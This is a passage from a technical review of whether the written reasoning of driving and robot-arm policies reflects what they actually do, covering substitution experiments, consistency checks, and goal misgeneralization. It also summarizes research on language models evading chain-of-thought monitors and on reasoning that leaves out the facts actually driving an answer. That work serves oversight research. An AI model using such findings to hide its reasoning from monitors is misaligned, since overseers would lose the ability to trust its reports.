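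In the formal account, check 2 compares the justification with the scene description, but Gemini's instructions are to compare it with the camera image and ignore the description. This creates two further problems. If the planner invents a cyclist in the description and then bases its justification on that cyclist, the output fails both checks, even though the justification follows correctly from the description. And if the description omits a pedestrian that the justification cites, both could pass even though they don't match.

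Under the instructions, a justification also counts as consistent with the path if it is too vague to contain a claim about movement. "Proceed with care" would therefore pass check 5 more easily than "decelerate to a stop". Foutter and colleagues don't report whether the justifications became vaguer during training, so part of the improvement might have come from vaguer text, which is less useful for diagnosis.

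All of this testing was open-loop, meaning the planner predicted a path for a recorded scene and no car followed it. In closed-loop driving, a small error changes what the cameras see next, so the policy has to reason about a situation it created. Foutter and colleagues list the reliance on open-loop testing as a limitation.

### Hazards added to the image

They also tested whether consistency helps in unusual situations. They used Gemini to add a hazard to the camera images of 66 scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then scored whether the reasoning identified the hazard, whether the path was a sensible response to it, and whether the reasoning and the path were consistent.

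| Clear success | Pinocchio-trained planner | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 18.2% | 16.9% |
| Path | 31.8% | 15.4% |
| Both, and consistent | 7.6% | 4.6% |

The abstract describes the last row as a 1.6-fold improvement. The percentages correspond to about 5 of 66 scenes for the Pinocchio-trained planner, 3 of 65 for Alpamayo, and 3 of 66 for each of the planners with the path reward and the reference reward. The two-scene difference between the Pinocchio-trained planner and Alpamayo could easily be chance.

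The other rows are more informative. The Pinocchio-trained planner's path reacted well in about 21 scenes, but its reasoning clearly recognized the hazard in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path responded to something the text had missed, misplaced or described vaguely. We would expect this if the image still influenced the path by a route that bypassed the written reasoning, even after training for consistency.

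Individual scenes also show the opposite mismatch. After Gemini added a cyclist, the planner with the path reward wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it should yield, but its planned path steered without braking. Both texts accounted for the danger, so more training on recognizing cyclists probably wouldn't fix either path.

### What happened when researchers replaced the reasoning

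In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of three driving policies in the CARLA driving simulator while keeping the other inputs fixed. The five checks don't include this kind of intervention. As a control, they put each policy's own text back in the same way, and the policy's path stayed essentially unchanged.

ORION, which answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right action before it plans, scored best on consistency. Its stated intention matched its speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. But the text influenced the car without its meaning playing a part. When the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian blocking the lane and the need to stop, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.2 meters per second instead of 6.5. One of its own texts did make it brake, but shuffling the words or replacing them with enough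 repetitions of the word "depicts" had almost the same effect.

Alpamayo 1.5 showed the reverse, because its text could disagree with its speed and still affect its driving. When it approached a stopped car, its text and speed agreed in as few as 13% of cases, partly because the text still called for braking after Alpamayo's own car had nearly stopped. Yet text about an obstacle shortened the distance it predicted it would travel in two seconds by 0.35 to 0.39 meters, and text about a clear road lengthened that distance by 0.08 meters. In full runs with the text about a stopped car, it had traveled 20 meters less than normal after 5.9 seconds.

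These results support Foutter and colleagues' claim that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness. They also go beyond it, because the policy with the better agreement had the less meaningful text. Checks 1 and 2 might still have flagged ORION, which invented objects in 60% to 72% of cases when approaching a pedestrian in its lane from more than 10 meters away. But that would have been evidence of poor perception, not of a disconnected path.

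The finding about Alpamayo is also compatible with the 200-scene study, because reinforcement learning may strengthen the text's effect on the path without improving the text. The same inserted texts affected Alpamayo R1 much less than version 1.5, shortening its travel by only 0.04 to 0.07 meters. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but they also say version 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data.

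CARLA's images differ from the real-world video that Alpamayo learned from, which may have weakened the influence of its cameras and exaggerated that of its text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, repeated the test on 349 recorded real drives in Alpamayo's own format. They measured

Δ = D(a_edit, a) − D(a_paraphrase, a)

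D is the distance between two paths, a is the original path, a_edit is the path after a change of meaning, and a_paraphrase is the path after a rewording that keeps the meaning. The subtraction removes the effect of wording alone.

Edits that changed the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning moved its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking its cameras did. Manalu and colleagues call this effect weak, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and the strongest edit still moved the end of the path by 2.1 meters, about the width of a car. The researchers also tested AutoVLA, which generates its path as tokens after its reasoning.

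| Policy | Agreement between text and path | Effect of changing the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ORION, Nguyen and colleagues | 74–100%, speed | Not in the direction of the text |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Nguyen and colleagues | 13–100%, speed | In the direction of the text |
| AutoVLA, Manalu and colleagues | 187 of 202 scenes, left or right | Less than half that of deleting the text |
| Alpamayo 1.5, Manalu and colleagues | 71 of 155 scenes, left or right | 14–19% of blanking the cameras |

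The two studies found the same pattern but differ on how strongly the text controls Alpamayo. Alpamayo's 71 of 155 may be an underestimate, because Manalu and colleagues looked at which side of the starting position the path ended on, and Alpamayo's "left" can mean a nudge within the lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left and still end up to the right of where it started. Foutter and colleagues warned Gemini about this problem in their labeling instructions.

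Manalu and colleagues also edited the video to remove the object that the reasoning had named, such as a stopped truck. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the reasoning depends on the scene. But the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo's reasoning changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same.

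How much the text matters can also depend on what is in the road. Nguyen and colleagues placed real obstacles in the simulator and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. Without that statement, Alpamayo 1.5 had stopped every time. With it, the policy hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The statement had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. If an engineer finds "the road is clear" in the log after a collision, that sentence may have caused the crash or made no difference.

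## DeepThinkVLA: what happened when researchers rewrote its reasoning

DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms, raises the same problem as Alpamayo. Two 2026 studies of it seem to contradict each other. In one, giving the policy correct reasoning raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. In the other, replacing its reasoning with gibberish made no measurable difference.

### A paragraph before every ten actions

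DeepThinkVLA has 2.9 billion parameters and starts from π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. Every ten time steps, it writes a short paragraph based on new camera images and the instruction. For "turn on the stove", the paragraph gives the positions of the stove, its knob and the robot arm, and ends with the next step, turning the knob. The model then computes ten actions of seven numbers each. It computes all 70 numbers at once because generating text and actions in a single stream of tokens had lowered π0-FAST's success on LIBERO from 85.5% to 81.3%.

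As in ECoT, the images and the instruction can also affect the actions directly.

To make the training labels, the developers selected the moments in recorded demonstrations when the gripper opened or closed. A large vision-language model received the images from those moments, in order, and wrote a paragraph and a subtask for each. A smaller model then labeled the frames in between. The prompt printed in *DeepThinkVLA* required each subtask to match the change between one image and the next, so the labeling model was given images showing what the robot was about to do. The prompt also prohibited mentioning whether the previous step had succeeded. This makes the text less useful for diagnosis, because the policy has learned to describe the scene after a missed grasp without recording the miss.

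After imitating these demonstrations, the policy practices in simulation with reinforcement learning. A run earns a reward for completing the task and a small one for laying out the reasoning correctly. Nothing scores what the reasoning contains. The policy attempts the same task several times, and every token in run i gets the same credit:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If three of four runs succeed, each token in the successful runs gets a credit of +0.58 and each token in the failed run gets −1.73, ignoring the small reward for layout. If a successful run contains the false sentence "the pot is in the gripper", training makes that sentence more likely too. This method can strengthen the link between text and movement where the link helps, but it doesn't require that link. In the language-model experiments by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, rewarding correct answers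 often reduced the influence of the reasoning.

### The developers' own tests

The developers replaced the reasoning at run time in two ways.

| Reasoning | All four LIBERO subsets | LIBERO-Goal only |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Blank placeholders | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Random text | 85.1% | 60.2% |

The policy performed almost as well without its text, but random text greatly reduced its performance on LIBERO-Goal. *DeepThinkVLA* explains this as "dual-channel" behavior, in which the policy uses coherent text when there is some and relies on the image when there is none.

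It isn't clear which version of the policy these figures describe. The first row matches the scores reported elsewhere for the policy before reinforcement learning, and the second matches the scores after it.

The developers also retrained the policy without any reasoning, using the same reinforcement learning. This version succeeded 93.8% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the full policy. Since blanking the text at run time lowered success so little, most of that gap probably comes from training on reasoning, much as Chen and colleagues found for ECoT.

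The paper's main claim is that the robot's actions depend on its written reasoning only after reinforcement learning. To test this, the developers restricted the arm's joints in the simulator, so the robot had to carry out the same steps with different movements. Success fell by 32.0 points for the version trained only by imitation, about as much as for π0-FAST, which writes no reasoning. After reinforcement learning, it fell by only 24.4 points.

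| Version, with restricted joints | Own reasoning | Placeholders | Cost of removing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64.8% | 60.5% | 4.3 points |
| With reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 68.8% | 3.8 points |

The last column doesn't fit the claim, because removing the text hurt performance about as much before reinforcement learning as after it. The training made the policy better at coping with restricted joints, but these results don't show that the policy came to depend more on its reasoning.

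### A wrong instruction with the right reasoning

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, where the image alone doesn't reveal the task. They changed the objects named in the instruction, in the reasoning or in both, and ran 600 episodes for each combination. An episode counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

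| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Derived from that instruction | 11.5% |
| Same wrong instruction | Correct | 59.3% |

The episodes in the last two rows had the same instructions and starting positions but different reasoning, and success rose from 11.5% to 59.3%. It rose on all ten tasks, by 10.0 to 86.7 percentage points. If the reasoning had no effect and success on each task were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of it rising on all ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, which is the p-value Trinh and colleagues report.

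Before running the last condition, the researchers recorded a prediction that correct reasoning would bring the policy to within 5 to 15 points of its normal success rate. That would have meant that the reasoning almost alone determined which object the robot went for. The shortfall was 38.0 points, and they report the prediction as falsified. The wrong instruction may have kept influencing the arm directly, or the policy may have done badly because it had two conflicting texts. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The supplied reasoning also reached the network in a slightly different form from the policy's own, and the researchers didn't measure how that alone affects success.

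Whether the reasoning or the instruction mattered more varied by task. For turning on the stove, DeepThinkVLA succeeded more often with correct reasoning and a wrong instruction (90.0%) than with wrong reasoning and a correct instruction (60.0%). For putting the bowl on the stove, the rates were 33.3% and 83.3%, respectively.

The 47.8-point gain also combines the effects of removing wrong reasoning and supplying correct reasoning. The researchers could have separated these effects by running episodes with the wrong instruction and no reasoning, but they didn't.

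A success rate doesn't show where the arm went when it failed. Trinh and colleagues looked at video of five stove-task episodes in which only the reasoning was wrong. In three, the reasoning named something that wasn't in the scene, such as a basket, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five episodes of one task are very little evidence, but they are the most direct sign that the arm responded to the meaning of the text and wasn't just disturbed by it.

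### Better reasoning, same success rate

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected the reasoning while the policy was writing it. Their method, TRUST, uses a separate model that takes the camera images and the text so far and estimates how likely the finished text is to be correct. When the estimate is too low, TRUST changes the probabilities of the next token:

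p′(w) ∝ p(w) · exp[β · (v(w) − v̄)]

Here p(w) is the policy's probability for a candidate token w, and v(w) is the estimated log-odds that the text will be correct if the policy writes w next. v̄ is the average of v over the ten most likely candidates, and β, which was 10 for DeepThinkVLA, sets the strength of the correction.

In a simplified case with two candidates, the policy is about to describe the gripper as either "holding" the pot (probability 0.6, v = −0.1) or "approaching" it (probability 0.4, v = 0.1). The new weights are 0.6 · e⁻¹ = 0.22 and 0.4 · e¹ = 1.09, so the probability of "approaching" rises from 40% to 83% without any change to the policy's parameters.

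Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, judged whether the text was correct. TRUST raised accuracy from 69.3% to 90.2% for statements about whether the robot was holding something, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for statements about which action to take. But the robot didn't do its tasks any better. Its success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with distracting objects and changed textures and lighting. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

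The judge found errors in 42.8% of the policy's reasoning traces. The developers' audit had passed more than 99% of 1,000 generated traces, but it checked for features such as an object name, a spatial term and a verb, which a false sentence can also contain. The 42.8% figure may overstate the error rate in ordinary runs, because Karnik and colleagues built their dataset from scenes where the policy's samples contradicted one another.

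They then ran a substitution test, repeating the same 100 episodes with different reasoning. The instruction was correct throughout.

| Reasoning supplied | Success |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| Correct | 89% |
| Wrong about what the robot is holding | 87% |
| Wrong about which object is which | 87% |
| Wrong about positions | 88% |
| Opposite action | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

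With 100 episodes, the test could miss a real effect of up to about 10 points in either direction. It rules out a large benefit from correct reasoning in these episodes, but not a small one.

Changing the reasoning text did change the movements. The gripper command differed from the original run in 18.6% to 26.7% of action chunks, depending on the change. But the figure was 19.1% with correct reasoning, 22.2% with gibberish and 18.6% with no text, so the size of the difference had little to do with the text's meaning. Some of the difference could also come from timing, since one slightly different movement early in an episode can shift every later grasp. None of the changes detectably altered how close the gripper came to its target on average, and the largest difference was 1.3 millimeters.

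### How often the fingers needed to move

Karnik and colleagues also compared the written reasoning with how the robot's fingers moved. They searched the reasoning for words about grasping and releasing, and found an intent to do one or the other in 81% of traces. They then checked whether the fingers moved more than 2 millimeters during the next ten actions.

| Finger movement after a stated grasp or release | Policy alone | With TRUST |
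|---|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| No detectable movement | 76.1% | about 76% |

The 9.0% is weaker evidence against the text than it looks, because the count includes chunks in which the fingers did not need to move. If the next step is to grasp a bowl, the policy may write "grasp the bowl" the whole time the open gripper is traveling towards it. Suppose a robot needs 12 chunks to pick something up and put it down, and closing and opening the fingers each take one chunk. The fingers then move in 2 chunks and stay still in the other 10, or 83% of the time. A policy that carried out its text perfectly could produce a figure like that if it mentioned grasping or releasing in every chunk.

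Karnik and colleagues don't report how many of the 76.1% required the fingers to move. Their keyword search could also have counted descriptions as intents. In one of their examples, the policy's reasoning describes the arm as "now grasping the cream cheese", a state that requires no further finger movement. Since the policy completed 79% of its tasks, the robot's fingers must usually have opened and closed at suitable times.

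Movements opposite to the text are harder to explain away. When the text called for a release, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%. The text may sometimes have described a step the gripper had not yet reached. In another of the study's examples, the policy writes that it is holding a moka pot and should put it on the stove, while the gripper is still empty. If the fingers then close on the pot, the movement contradicts the text but is correct.

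This also affects how to interpret the improvement with TRUST. The share of movements matching the text rose by five points, while the share of chunks with any finger movement hardly changed, from 23.9% to 24.4%. The fingers may have followed the better text. But the match would also improve, with no change in movement, if TRUST corrected "put the pot down" to "grasp the pot" when the fingers were about to close anyway.

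A fairer count would include only the moments when a movement is due, such as when an open gripper surrounds the object it has to pick up. The experimenter could reverse the text at those moments and see whether the gripper stays open.

### The same method in a driving policy

TRUST worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, where it raised the share of correct reasoning traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. When a different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored a sample of 100 scenes, the scores were lower but the improvement was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

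This time the driving improved too. Karnik and colleagues ran the policy on 888 scenes in a simulator where the car's movements affected what its cameras showed next. On the 300 hardest scenes, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%, and the car's largest distance from the recorded path fell from an average of 67.3 meters to 59.6 meters.

The "hardest" scenes are those in which the car without TRUST strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded path. Some of those runs probably went badly by chance, so a second attempt would tend to go better with any method. The percentages work out to 14 fewer collisions in the 300 hard scenes but 8 fewer in all 888, so collisions in the other 588 rose from 98 to 104. A fairer comparison is with a method that generates four reasoning traces and uses the one with the best score, because it gets the same advantage from the choice of scenes. That method also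 brought the car closer to the recorded path (61.7 meters) but left the collision rate in the hard scenes at 15.3%.

One way to check whether the car did what the text described is to look at how its speed changed after statements about braking. On the hard scenes, the number of these statements rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the "total speed change" after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 meters per second. The paper doesn't state what these totals are summed over, which matters a great deal for interpreting them.

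| If the total covers | Slowing per statement, policy alone | Slowing per statement, with TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| All statements in all 300 scenes | 0.003 m/s | 0.004 m/s |
| One average scene | 0.93 m/s | 1.19 m/s |

Under the first interpretation, the car hardly slowed after a braking statement. The second is more physically plausible, and it would mean that the total grew mainly because the number of statements more than doubled. The method also tends to show some slowing because it compares the speed at the time of the statement with the lowest of three speeds measured over the next second.

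One substitution in Alpamayo's reasoning is easier to interpret. The model was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning about the yellow arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop, and its error fell from 8.83 to 2.02 meters. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that inserted text shifts Alpamayo 1.5's behavior in the direction of the text's meaning.

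### Why the two robot studies disagree

In every test that Karnik and colleagues ran on DeepThinkVLA, the instruction was correct, so the policy could get the goal from it even if the reasoning was useless. Results from Trinh and colleagues show how much this redundancy can hide the effect of the reasoning. Correct reasoning raised the score by 20.8 points when the instruction was also correct (from 76.5 to 97.3) and by 47.8 points when the instruction was wrong (from 11.5 to 59.3). Wrong reasoning alone lowered the score by 20.8 points and a wrong instruction alone lowered it by 38.0, a total of 58.8. Making both wrong lowered it by 85.8, so each text partly made up for errors in the other.

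The policy can work without its reasoning because the reasoning is redundant. But wrong reasoning still lowered its LIBERO-Goal score by 20.8 points, even when the instruction was correct. Karnik and colleagues, by contrast, found that naming the wrong objects did not lower performance.

Part of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. Trinh and colleagues had earlier measured how much wrong object names hurt performance across all four LIBERO subsets, using a slightly different software setup.

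| Subset | What the policy needs from language | Cost of wrong names in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points |
| Long | Very little, since most scenes have one task | 4.7 points |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The low figure for the Object subset fits a finding by Lian and colleagues. They removed the instruction from a different policy and found that it hardly needed language when each scene was paired with one task.

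LIBERO-Goal made up about a quarter of the 1,509 episodes in the TRUST study. With that mix, these figures imply an average drop in success of about 8 points. In the 100-episode test, wrong object names changed success by +1 point, with a 95% interval from −5 to +7. The mix of tasks therefore explains much of the disagreement but not quite all of it, unless those 100 episodes included a smaller share of Goal tasks, and the paper doesn't give their breakdown.

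It may also matter which part of the text is wrong. Trinh and colleagues also tried changes such as shuffling the reasoning's sentences and reversing its direction words, but none did as much damage as changing object names. Perhaps the policy uses the text to help choose an object and the image to decide when to close the robot's fingers. That would explain why TRUST didn't raise success. TRUST corrected statements about the grasp and the next action, which the policy may hardly use, and the policy already identified objects correctly 94.4% of the time. But this explanation doesn't account for the 100-episode test, where wrong object names had no visible effect.

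The two studies also changed the reasoning in different ways. Trinh and colleagues changed every mention of an object, which left no correct name in the reasoning. Karnik and colleagues changed only one type of statement, so the correct name may have remained elsewhere in the paragraph.

Results with random text are just as hard to compare across studies. Random text lowered success on LIBERO-Goal to 60.2% in the developers' test but had no measurable effect in the 100-episode test. The two tests may have used very different random text, and one may have included the names of real objects.

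The two groups may also have used different versions of the policy. Karnik and colleagues used the one trained with reinforcement learning, while Trinh and colleagues say only that they used a "released checkpoint." If that was the imitation-only version, the text strongly influenced the arm before any reinforcement learning, which contradicts the developers' account. If both groups used the same version, training can't explain why their results disagree.

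The results make the most sense if the object names in the reasoning influence which object the robot goes for, mostly in scenes with more than one plausible target. To check this, one group could test both sets of changes on the same version of the policy, using LIBERO-Goal with a correct instruction, and record which object the gripper reaches as well as whether the task succeeds.

Until someone does that, an engineer reading DeepThinkVLA's log has more reason to suspect a wrong object name than a wrong statement about the grasp. If the text wrongly names the cream cheese and the robot picks it up, the text may well have contributed to the error. But the evidence so far suggests that correcting a sentence that describes an empty gripper as holding a pot wouldn't have made the task succeed. Unfortunately, the policy seldom names the wrong object, while its statements about the grasp are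 wrong about 30% of the time.

### When a task requires the reasoning

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model's written reasoning should be informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. As *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the argument, earlier examples of misleading reasoning came from tasks that the model could do without reasoning, so it could settle on an answer internally and then write a justification for it. If the model can't reach the answer without writing, the text must be part of how it gets there.

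Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why some tasks would require writing.

1. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers.
2. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it again.
3. So a calculation with enough steps in sequence has to pass through the text at some point.
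4. Models learn from human writing, so by default the words in that text have their usual meanings.

The argument's last step is an observation about current models, and training could change it. According to Trinh and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues also tested the argument by forcing a wrong intermediate step into a model's reasoning, and the final answer changed to match.

DeepThinkVLA doesn't meet the condition on the tasks tested so far. It succeeded 96.5% of the time on LIBERO with its reasoning blanked out, and in 91 of 100 LIBERO-Plus episodes with no reasoning. The argument is therefore no basis for expecting its written reasoning to explain its movements on those tasks.

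Many robot tasks are probably similar, because the robot can see some of what a language model would have to write down. A language model solving an algebra problem has to write down an intermediate result to use it later, but a robot that has put a bowl in a drawer can look at the drawer. Written reasoning is more likely to be necessary when the scene doesn't show what has already happened, as in the task by Xu, Li and Ye, where a radio could look the same before and after the robot pressed its button.

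In the 59.3% condition, the instruction was wrong and only the reasoning named the right goal, so the policy needed the reasoning for information rather than calculation. In normal use, the policy writes its reasoning from the image and the instruction, so the text can't contain anything about the user's goal that those two inputs lack. The experiment shows that DeepThinkVLA can act on information in its text, but not that the text adds any information in normal use.

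A designer can make the text necessary in this sense by withholding the instruction from the executor, as Hi Robot does.

Bürger and colleagues show that even necessary reasoning can leave out something important. They gave a language model, Qwen3-8B, the records of patients with thyroid disease and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning. Then they removed one fact from the record and calculated

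R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

p₁ is the probability of a correct diagnosis with the fact, and p₀ is the probability without it. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 20%, so the fact must have contributed to at least 20% of the correct answers. The reasoning should then cite the fact in at least that share of them.

R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry in the record about the hormone thyroxine, though the model almost never gave either as a reason. When the researchers kept reasoning written without the fact and added the fact only once the model had settled on its answer, the effect was 7% of its usual size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So the facts had influenced the diagnosis mostly by changing the reasoning.

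Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish reasoning that a model needs for the task from reasoning that it needs for the particular fact someone is looking for. They suspect that text becomes reliable about a fact only when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments used language models with at most 31 billion parameters and didn't involve robots.

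The same distinction applies to a robot's log. Suppose a robot clearing a kitchen can't finish without written notes to keep track of which cupboards it has filled. The notes could be accurate about the cupboards but leave out why the robot keeps putting glasses on the lowest shelf, which might be a habit from its training kitchens. If an engineer removes the notes and the robot fails, that shows the task depends on them. To find out whether the notes control the choice of shelf, the engineer has to change what is written in them about the shelf.

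## A wrong subtask: telling a wrong goal from a misperception or a poor plan

Even when the text controls the arm, an engineer may not know why the text is wrong. For example, Hi Robot's command to pick up a plastic bowl could have come from ignoring the request or misidentifying the bowl.

### One cup, four explanations

A china cup and an empty chip bag are on a table. A trash bin stands beside the table, and the sink is across the kitchen. A user asks a robot to clear the table, expecting dishes to go in the sink and trash in the bin. The robot writes "put the cup in the bin" and then does so.

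The words and the movement agree, and the grasp went well, so this isn't an execution failure. At least four causes remain.

- Misperception: the robot took the cup for a disposable one.
- Misread request: it recognized the cup but took "clear the table" to mean "throw everything away".
- Poor plan: it was trying to get the cup to the sink and used the bin to carry everything across the kitchen in one trip.
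- Learned goal: it has learned to empty tables into the nearest container, because the tables in its training data mostly held trash and stood next to a bin. Rewording the request makes little difference.

The subtask is the same in all four cases, but the repairs differ. More pictures of cups would help only with the first cause. The table shows what each explanation predicts under five tests.

| Test | Misperception | Misread request | Poor plan | Learned goal |
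|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a cup nobody could take for trash | Sink | Bin | Bin | Bin |
| Ask the model what the object is | "A disposable cup" | "A china cup" | "A china cup" | "A china cup" |
| Forbid throwing anything away | Anywhere but the bin | Sink | Perhaps still the bin, to carry the cup | Off the table by any route, perhaps still the bin |
| Supply the subtask "put the cup in the sink" | May look for a different cup | Sink | Sink | Sink |
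| Put the sink beside the table and the bin across the kitchen | Cup and bag both go in the bin | Cup and bag both go in the bin | Cup in the sink, bag in the bin | Cup and bag both go in the sink |

The last test distinguishes most of the explanations, because a robot whose only goal is to empty the table will put even the chip bag in the sink. The first test can distinguish a misperception from a misread request, which the last test can't. Neither test requires the robot to answer a question or understand a prohibition. An engineer would have to run each test several times, since the causes can combine and the same policy may act differently from run to run.

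*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) does something similar for navigation robots. It defines an expected output and a separate score for each of a robot's capabilities, so a tester can trace a failure to perception, memory, planning or decision. The list doesn't include goals, so a robot that had learned to empty tables would probably count as a bad planner.

### Where the tests can mislead

Asking the model about the cup works only if the answer uses the same information as the choice of subtask. A planner might correctly answer "a china cup" and still not use that fact when it plans. A policy that outputs only movements can't answer in words, so *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) has the robot answer with a simple action instead, such as placing a dummy object on one of several pictures. The policies did well on color, shape and rough object identity, but much worse on categories that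 need richer knowledge. So a robot might recognize a cup without knowing that people wash and reuse cups, which would be a fifth cause of a wrong subtask, somewhere between a misperception and a poor plan.

Prohibitions are even less reliable. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added phrases with "not" or "don't" about irrelevant objects to the instructions for π0. The gripper then approached the right object in 71.9% of trials, down from 99.0% with the original instructions. If the robot bins the cup after the user has forbidden it, the policy may have failed to process the word "don't". A positive instruction, such as "put all the dishes in the sink", is a better test.

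Giving the robot the right subtask shows whether it could have done the right thing, but does little to separate the four causes. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines misalignment by whether a robot should do something, as opposed to whether it could. This distinction doesn't identify the cause in the cup case, because a robot that mistook the cup for trash could also have put it in the sink, and throwing it away would have been right if the cup were disposable.

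### Goal misgeneralization

The fourth cause is an example of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for cases where a trained agent keeps its skills in a new environment but scores badly because it appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. The paper contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible.

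*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning, which matters here because many robot policies learn by imitation and never receive a reward. Under its definition, the system must be able to achieve the intended goal, but its behavior must be consistent with a different one, which it doesn't need to represent internally. This can happen even when the designers specified the task correctly.

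Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This behavior fitted two goals, "move right" and "go to the end wall", so they built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The last test in the cup table also uses a scene in which the candidate goals require different actions.

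This kind of failure can occur only if training is varied enough to teach real skills and some other goal coincides with the intended one in training but not in the new situation. A possible remedy is to separate the two goals in some of the training data. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. For the robot, the equivalent would be some demonstrations in which the nearest container is the wrong one.

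An agent can also learn to pursue a step towards the goal as a goal in itself. In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys were plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low in the new environment and, on average over its paths τ,

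p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the policy is an "agent" pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The right side is its probability if the policy is a "device", a fixed rule without a goal, averaged over possible rules. In small grid mazes, for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, the negative logarithms of these probabilities were 14.1 for the agent and 30 for the device. A smaller number means a more probable path, so this policy counts as an agent with the wrong goal. For a policy that got stuck after starting from a new square, the numbers were 72 and 69, which slightly favors the device.

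They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments. It also wouldn't show from a single run whether the robot in the cup case had the wrong goal or misperceived the cup. A robot that carries a cup smoothly to the bin looks like an agent whose goal is a cup in the bin, even if it mistook the cup for trash.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses two checks that would transfer better to a kitchen. It first checks that agents are competent by testing them in levels where the intended and unintended goals require the same behavior. Then it measures how well they achieve the unintended goal in levels where the two goals require different behavior. For the robot, the first check would use tables that hold only trash. The second would use tables that hold both trash and other items, and would score the robot by how empty it leaves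 them.

The distinction matters because greater skill can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans with a model of how the world works. A better model should make incompetent behavior less common, but if the policy's measure of success is wrong, the policy will also pursue the wrong outcome more competently. For example, a robot that wrongly aims to bin cups would bin more of them if its grasp improved.

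### Competent robots, wrong objects

Several recent experiments on VLA policies come close to testing for goal misgeneralization, though they usually call the problem something else, such as "vision shortcuts". Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to ask for a different object. The new object was visible and within reach, and in simulation the policies' training had also included it. The table covers two of the four policies they tested.

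| Policy and setting | Went for the requested object | Went for the scene's usual object | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The robots still acted skillfully while pursuing an object that nobody had asked for. The request was still represented in the network, since a simple classifier could identify the newly requested object almost perfectly from the network's internal activity. Language also affected behavior, since replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered π0.5's success on the usual LIBERO-Object tasks from 98.2% to 64.9%.

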